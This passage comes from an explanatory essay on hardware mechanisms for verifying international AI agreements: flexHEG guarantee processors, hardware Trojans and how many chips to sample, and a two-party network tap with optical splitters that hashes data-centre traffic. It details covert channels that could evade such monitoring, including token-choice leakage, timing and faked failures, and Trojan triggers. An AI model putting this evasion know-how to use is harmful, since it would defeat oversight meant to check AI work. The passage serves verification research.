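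Aarne and Petrie's broadest reply is that governments will build something like flexHEG only if they come to think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that such governments would impose oversight anyway. If the alternative is foreign inspectors reading training code, flexHEG is clearly more private. The reply is weaker if the technology lets governments afford controls they would otherwise have found too costly. Aarne and Petrie add that modern technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a determined state. That may be true within its borders, but sharing control over chips in a rival's data centres would be new.

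### From a published design to a finished chip

Even the firmest limits in flexHEG assume that the manufactured processor matches its published design. Aarne and Petrie name two existing open designs for a hardware root of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible foundations for flexHEG. OpenTitan began as a design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that goes inside data-centre processors. Anyone can read the designs and look for mistakes.

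An open design can still contain a weakness that its designers planted. Aarne and Petrie cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that experts from rival states could write a new design together and justify each choice to one another.

To turn the design into a chip, software converts the circuit description into a layout of transistors and wires, a factory prints the layout onto silicon, and other companies may test and package the result. At some point the chip also gets its secret key. A change at any of these stages would not show up in the published design. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that a verifier also has to know that a signature comes from a key in the expected hardware. Even a flawless chip offers no protection if the factory has also certified a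 key that belongs to a fake.

A *hardware Trojan* is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. It often has a trigger, which keeps it dormant until some condition is met, and a payload, which does the damage. A Trojan in a guarantee processor might stop the operation counter whenever a particular 64-bit number appeared in the data, so that an owner who knew the number could cheat. Another might leak the owner's data or lock the chip. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to find the trigger, because there are 2^64 possible numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

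According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), the risk of Trojans is concentrated in the early stages of design and manufacturing. These stages attract attackers because one change can spread to an entire production run. Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would probe or alter thousands of finished chips one by one.

Engineers can look for Trojans before manufacture, but *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) notes that this still depends on labour-intensive simulation and analysis. The paper surveys how language models can help, such as by identifying which parts of a chip need protection and planning the tests, and tries these methods on an open-source Nvidia AI accelerator.

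### Looking inside the silicon

Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,100 nanometres. An inspector can therefore shine infrared light through the back of a bare chip and photograph the circuits on the other side. This doesn't damage the chip, so it can still be used afterwards. But a microscope working in air can't separate details much closer than half a wavelength, or about 550 nanometres. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so a square 550 nanometres wide contains about 30 of them. Infrared images could reveal a missing or extra block of circuitry, but not a few rewired transistors.

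*Delayering* shows much more. A laboratory strips off the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, reconstructs the circuit and compares it with the design. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes this kind of destructive analysis as one way to find hardware Trojans. It produces an enormous amount of data, since at 10 nanometres per pixel, one square millimetre of a single layer takes 10 billion pixels.

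The guarantee processor would be far smaller than the AI chip, which would make it easier to check, but it would not be tiny. Ideally, it could repeat samples of the AI chip's calculations, and *Technical Options* suggests giving it about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, so if transistor count scales with computing power, the guarantee processor would have about a billion. The 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser chose for warhead inspections has a few thousand.

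Some Trojans are also hard to see. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), which examines how well a chip's standard building blocks lend themselves to Trojans, cites 2013 research on changing only the doping, the traces of other elements added to silicon. This changes how a transistor behaves but leaves the wiring as designed. In 2014, other researchers described how to read such circuits, so whether an inspection finds these Trojans depends on the laboratory's imaging method.

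### How many chips to destroy

Delayering destroys the chip, so no chip examined this way can go into service. Inspectors have to judge a batch from a random sample, much as an arms inspector takes home one copy of an instrument to examine and uses another.

Let *p* be the share of chips in the batch that contain a Trojan, and *k* the number that the inspectors pick at random. The chance that one pick is clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *k* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore

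1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1,000 chips in a batch of 100,000 are bad, *p* is 0.01, and a sample of 300 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the batch hardly matters, since a sample of 300 would work equally well on a batch of a million with 10,000 bad chips. The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every Trojan it examines. If it recognises only half, the probability falls to 78%.

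If the attacker altered only ten of the 100,000 chips, inspectors would have just a 3% chance of finding one with the same sample of 300. To reach 95%, they would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, more than a quarter of the batch.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. At that rate, a manufacturer that slipped in 1,000 bad devices would have a 63% chance of getting caught. With ten bad devices, the chance would be 1%.

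Inspecting a sample of chips is better at protecting limits on training than at protecting one owner's secrets. Secretly training a large model would take thousands of altered chips, so a sample has a good chance of exposing the tampering. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model from the system. One would also be enough to spy on whatever passed through it.

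Targeting is harder if nobody can predict where a chip will go, so Aarne and Petrie would assign finished devices to customers at random. A company that bought 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would then have less than a 10% chance of receiving any of the ten bad ones. Random assignment does not protect against someone who intercepts the delivery afterward.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, sketches how to prevent cheating when chips are randomly selected for destructive inspection. The manufacturer would list every chip in a public register, which would then be shuffled using random numbers from a public source. The organisers could include some deliberately altered chips to test whether the inspectors detect them. The notes do not settle how to prove that a partly dissolved chip is the one on the register, or how to prevent an inspector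 from falsely reporting a Trojan.

### Combining the methods

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that a factory has made the chip it was supposed to make. It evaluates existing countermeasures against a threat model covering design through manufacturing, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. This conclusion is plausible given the gaps in the main methods.

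| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | Can the chip be used afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Faults and crude changes | A Trojan with a rare trigger | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Missing or extra blocks | A few altered transistors | Yes |
| Delayering a sample | Small changes to the circuit | Bad chips outside the sample, and perhaps altered doping | No |
| Monitoring the factory | Diverted chips and unauthorised production | A flaw already in the design | Yes |

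Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They also want neutral bodies to do the verification, and ways for manufacturers to share data with those bodies without exposing trade secrets. By this standard, a guarantee processor would deserve the strictest checks, since a Trojan in it could falsify every claim about the AI chip. American officials are also moving towards graded checks. In August 2026 the National Security Agency published a catalogue of deliberate threats to custom chips and the first of three planned levels of assurance, according to the chip-security company Rambus.

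Another option reduces the need to inspect a rival's silicon. Two blocs of states could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would release an output only if both processors produced it. A Trojan in one processor could not change the output. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative cost of 10% of the AI chip's price instead of 5%. But either bloc could lock the device by making its processor disagree, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

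### What exists so far

Several components of flexHEG already exist. Companies sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors, network cards encrypt traffic at high speed, and open root-of-trust designs are available. *Technical Options* also mentions a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. These are still far from a sealed processor that can read an AI chip's data and prove claims about it. In April 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox* still described flexHEG as a proposal and predicted that older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none.

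*Technical Options* outlines four projects to close the gap: a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips, an open guarantee processor, a reliable record of what the chips calculated, and software that checks the record against a rule. It estimates the total cost at $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. On that timeline, a project that began in December 2026 would finish no earlier than late 2028. The original goal was large-scale deployment by 2027.

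Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be more secure but would take longer. *Technical Options* estimates that chips without the feature would stop mattering for the most advanced AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work on it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues doubt that verification on the AI chip itself can be made secure without a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. The same hardware both does the work and checks it, so a security improvement may require changes to the whole chip, and chipmakers have strong commercial reasons not to delay or slow their products. Without such an effort, Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws that let owners get around them, especially if the rules are complex or change often. FlexHEG's rules would be complex and would change often.

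The paper instead proposes separating the verification hardware from the AI hardware, so that each can specialise. Putting FlexHEG on a network card partly achieves this, because engineers could replace a faulty card and keep the AI chip. Both sides would still have to trust the card's processor, which other designs try to avoid by giving each side its own equipment.

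## Data-centre network taps that both sides can watch

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the Secure Gateway Device, a network tap designed for a treaty under which one state has to show another that a data centre does only the work it declares. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, and this one hashes everything that passes between the AI chips and the outside world. Each side supplies some of the device's processors and watches what the other side's processors send. The verifier stores the hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data behind them. Later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and ask the owner to account for them.

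With an ordinary tap, both states would have to trust the same processor. A processor supplied by the verifier might send the owner's models abroad, and one supplied by the owner might skip some of the traffic. Neither state could easily prove to the other that a complex chip hasn't been compromised, so the design doesn't use a shared processor.

The device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving a data centre unnoticed. It can't stop the work itself, but a hidden calculation is of little use if nobody outside can get the answer.

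### From packet to hash

When a chatbot in the data centre answers a customer, the reply leaves as a stream of packets, each with contents and a header that holds addresses and other details the network needs. Some header values are arbitrary. For example, when a computer opens a connection, it typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, any of which would work. An owner who chose the number deliberately could use it to send about 15 bits that a check of the contents would miss.

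The device removes this freedom before the packet leaves:

1. The two sides prepare a supply of shared random numbers in advance.
2. A processor called an *active warden* overwrites the arbitrary header values. It sets padding to zero and uses the random numbers for values that must be unpredictable.
3. The warden holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them no longer carry a message.
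4. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
5. The packets continue to the customer, and the hashes go to the verifier on a separate fibre.

The warden can't set every value to zero, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. It also has to record its changes. If it replaces port 40,000 with port 51,000, it must change the port back in the customer's replies, or the computer in the data centre won't recognise them. This takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

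The random numbers come from a *coin-flip protocol*. Each side picks a list of numbers and sends the other a hash that commits it to the list. Once both have committed, they reveal their lists and combine them bit by bit, as with the two shares of a Clipper key. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's list. As long as one side chose at random, the result is random. Both sides' generators hold the numbers before the warden uses them, so the verifier's generator must be unable to send them out of the building.

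### When a hash gives away its contents

Sending only hashes doesn't guarantee privacy, because if there are few possible messages, the verifier can hash them all and look for matches. Chatbots often send replies one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read every reply.

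Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens each hash should cover to prevent this. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try about 5.2 × 10^20 sequences in a month, enough to cover every three-token sequence and about a third of four-token sequences. But language is predictable, and if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, the chip could try every plausible six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token ones. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing 100 packets at a time.

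The owner's privacy therefore depends on a setting, but the owner can monitor it. If the hash processor began hashing smaller groups, it would produce more hashes, and the owner would see the increase in a copy of the verifier's traffic.

### Glass as the root of trust

That copy comes from a *passive optical splitter*, which divides the light in one fibre between two others. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes the simplest kind as two strands of glass fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other. It has no transistors or firmware. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the owner from interfering with the verifier's signal.

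The owner needs to recompute each hash, not just look at the copy, because a hash looks like random noise and a dishonest processor could send 256 bits of a customer's message in place of a 256-bit hash. The same data always gives the same hash, so the owner, who has the data, would notice if a single bit were wrong. A later version of the system also signs the hashes, which could bring back the covert channel. Unless the scheme allowed only one valid signature for each message, the processor could hide data in the random number used to make a signature.

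The light could also carry a hidden signal in its timing, wavelength or polarisation. The owner therefore runs a second re-timing stage, which receives the hashes and sends them out again as fresh light. The verifier might worry that this stage alters the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the stage's output to the verifier's hash processor.

| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side can check it |
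|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | The owner recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer on the hash link | Owner | The verifier's processor compares what it sent with what came out |
| Number generators | Each side relies on its own | Commitments prevent late changes |
| Active warden | Neither side has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed values |
| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both inspect them |

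Cankaya and colleagues say that this arrangement "places the root of trust in physics". That is fair for the splitter itself, since no software update can change how fused glass divides light. But someone still has to check that the part in the rack is only fused glass, which is far easier than inspecting a chip with billions of transistors. Cankaya's later working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests inspecting splitters under a microscope and making them easy to swap, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

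Each side still needs processors it trusts. Even turning light into bits takes a complex signal processor. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain for one takes years, even if only one state has to trust it. The United States and China might manage this, but most other countries would have to rely on an ally's chips.

### Checking a sample later

The verifier learns nothing from the hashes until it challenges some of them. The owner then has to produce the original data. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the owner fails the challenge. If the hash matches, a protected facility reruns the calculation to check whether the declared model produced that output from that input.

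The verifier doesn't need to check everything. By the same formula that applies to sampling chips for Trojans, if the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, the chance that 3,200 random challenges catch at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 96%.

With 1,000 challenges, the chance falls to 63%, and with 10,000 it rises to 99.995%.

Even a small share of a large data centre's work can amount to many requests. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million. If a forbidden project needed only 1,000 requests a day and each record covered one request, 3,200 daily challenges would have about a 0.02% chance of finding a forbidden request on a given day, and about a 7% chance over a year. Random sampling is therefore much better at exposing a large hidden programme than at catching a few forbidden requests. Cankaya replies that one detection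 is enough to expose a state that wants to keep its cheating secret. Even a small risk of being caught may deter it if the penalty is severe enough.

The owner has to store all the data that the verifier might challenge. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second with every token in a 200-byte wrapper, would generate 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing a year's data on 28-terabyte drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and less wasteful wrappers would greatly reduce this cost.

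The stored record may matter more than the money. Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes a user's request after answering it, while this design requires the owner to keep customers' conversations for the period set in the treaty. The splitters and hashes protect the owner's secrets from the verifier, but they don't protect customers from the owner, or from a court or thief who gets access to the archive.

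### The room where the originals go

The gateway never sends the originals to the verifier, but the verifier's computers must examine some of them. Cankaya would have this done in a facility inside the owner's data centre, cut off from all other networks. It would contain at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Splitters would send the same data to every cluster. Each would rerun the challenged work, and a result would leave the facility only if the clusters agreed. Like the information barriers in nuclear inspections, the facility would reveal very little. If nothing was wrong, it might release only the hashes the verifier had challenged.

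Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which nobody in this arrangement fully trusts. Each side would therefore pair them with a much simpler computer of its own. The simple computer gives the AI chips the inputs and compares their output with the one the owner claimed. The chips never receive the claimed output, so a compromised chip can't copy it to fake a match.

The facility needs stricter protection than the rest of the building. The verifier's computers there can run new programs and handle the owner's model and customer data, so Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. One of these computers could also be made to disagree with the others, which would block the result and so leak one bit to the verifier. The two sides would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. The facility could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard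 than a whole data centre.

A failed match doesn't prove cheating, since a software fault or a cosmic ray could cause one. Treating every error as a violation would soon make the treaty unworkable, but a state that could always blame a malfunction could cheat with little risk. Cankaya leaves the procedure for telling malfunctions from cheating as an open problem.

The facility can run whatever checks the two sides agree on, including new checks on old records. Cankaya's examples include searching for forbidden uses such as covert influence campaigns, perhaps with AI "inspector agents" that read the material. The owner's cluster can block any result from leaving, although doing so would prompt an investigation. The design therefore limits how much the facility can reveal, and the owner can check that limit. A policy promise between the owner and the verifier governs what the facility searches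 for, and the customers whose conversations it reads are not party to that agreement.

### How much could still leak

The gateway leaves some room for hidden messages, most of it in the model's output. A chatbot picks each token partly at random. The owner can be required to record the starting value, or seed, for these random choices so that the facility can repeat them. But the rerun may differ slightly. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the chosen token. A check that allows for these differences also leaves a cheat some room to hide messages.

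Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom from earlier experiments on an open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Choosing freely among that many tokens could convey about 17 bits. The check left less than 0.5% of this, and 0.005 × 17 is about 0.1 bit per token. For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second, or 40 Mbit/s.

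At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU runs at full capacity and the owner controls all of the output. The 0.1 figure comes from tests of one model and one checking method, so it isn't a proven maximum for others.

The best remedy is to make the rerun exact, because an exact match every time would close this channel. The facility can add the numbers in the same order if the owner records the chip type, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya reports doing this in software for a small open model, though the program was not built for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also published software that gives identical results however the chips group requests. Even without exact matches, reducing the leak to 0.001 bit per token would cut the worst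 case to 400 kbit/s, and the same terabyte would take about 230 days to leak.

Alternatively, the warden could add a little noise when the model chooses each token, which would drown out the rounding differences. This would add only microseconds per token, but the warden would have to take part in producing every reply.

The other channels are much smaller. An owner could fake a chip failure partway through a reply, and the point where the reply stopped could convey up to 13 bits. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rate in one of Meta's large training runs, 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day, enough to convey roughly 1,000 bits. More frequent failures would look suspicious. The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window could carry about 19 bits, and their order potentially far more. If the warden fixes both, only the opening and closing of connections can still carry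 a message.

The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can write whatever they like. An owner could send secret instructions and, if the result were short enough, get it out through the remaining gaps. A thousand bits is enough to send a yes-or-no answer, though far too few to send a model. Preventing this would take other checks, such as accounting for how busy the chips are.

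### Guarding the other ways out

All these estimates assume that every signal leaves through the gateway. A forgotten cable or hidden radio would bypass it, and signals sent through power lines or heat could too. Cankaya and colleagues require physical monitoring of the building but leave the design of that monitoring to others.

In Cankaya's more detailed account, both sides would monitor the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters. The verifier would install radio and sound sensors that could send only an alarm. Filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise would weaken any hidden signal. The aim for the main data centre would be to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than blocking them completely.

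The owner needs the monitoring as much as the verifier does. The verifier's hash processor reads all the traffic unencrypted and could leak it through a transmitter hidden in its case, which a splitter on its fibre would not reveal. Glass splitters replace the chip that both sides would have had to trust, but the system still depends on guards and inspectors doing their jobs. Cankaya suggests that the owner could require inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

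### One layer out of six

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of evidence that states could combine.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip's own record of its work | Untrusted suppliers; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Hard to build, install and secure |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Unsolved problems in interpreting the readings |
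| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Hard for others to verify |

The Secure Gateway Device belongs to the second layer. Baker and colleagues imagined taps that both sides had vetted, and the splitters reduce the vetting that the processors need. The device sits at the edge of the data centre, so it captures questions and answers but not the data that chips exchange while processing them. Taps between the chips would give more direct evidence of training. But a splitter weakens the light, and Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says it is still unclear whether those links would need amplifiers.

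The layers partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. A hidden job that sent out only one bit might get past the gateway, but it would use more electricity than the declared work required. Neither method would find a secret data centre, which is a task for whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but the taps and the sensors would both need a trusted facility to analyse their evidence, so a flaw there could undermine both.

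### From simulation to hardware

Nobody had built the full device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in Python at about 39 Mbit/s, while their example data centre sends about 320 Gbit/s, about 8,000 times as much. Specialised hardware is much faster than a Python program, which makes the gap less daunting. They calculate that about an eighth of a $4,000 programmable chip could do the hashing, and other researchers have already built an active warden that handles 100 Gbit/s. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months. Letting skilled attackers try to defeat it would be a harder test.

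Later work has produced plans and tests of components. Cankaya writes in a working draft that nobody has yet built an active warden as a fixed circuit, which would be harder to subvert than the reprogrammable one. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether splitters work at the speeds of modern data-centre links. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed, describes the wider system as still in early development.

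Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest thing to a realistic trial. The company plans to fit verification equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails. The first version uses a different design, which relies on attestation and summaries of network traffic and doesn't keep the full traffic. Lucid also wants to develop and attack a system for rerunning calculations within 18 months. It cites a review by Amodo that rated the secure installation of taps and the security of the computers that rerun the work as "not on track".
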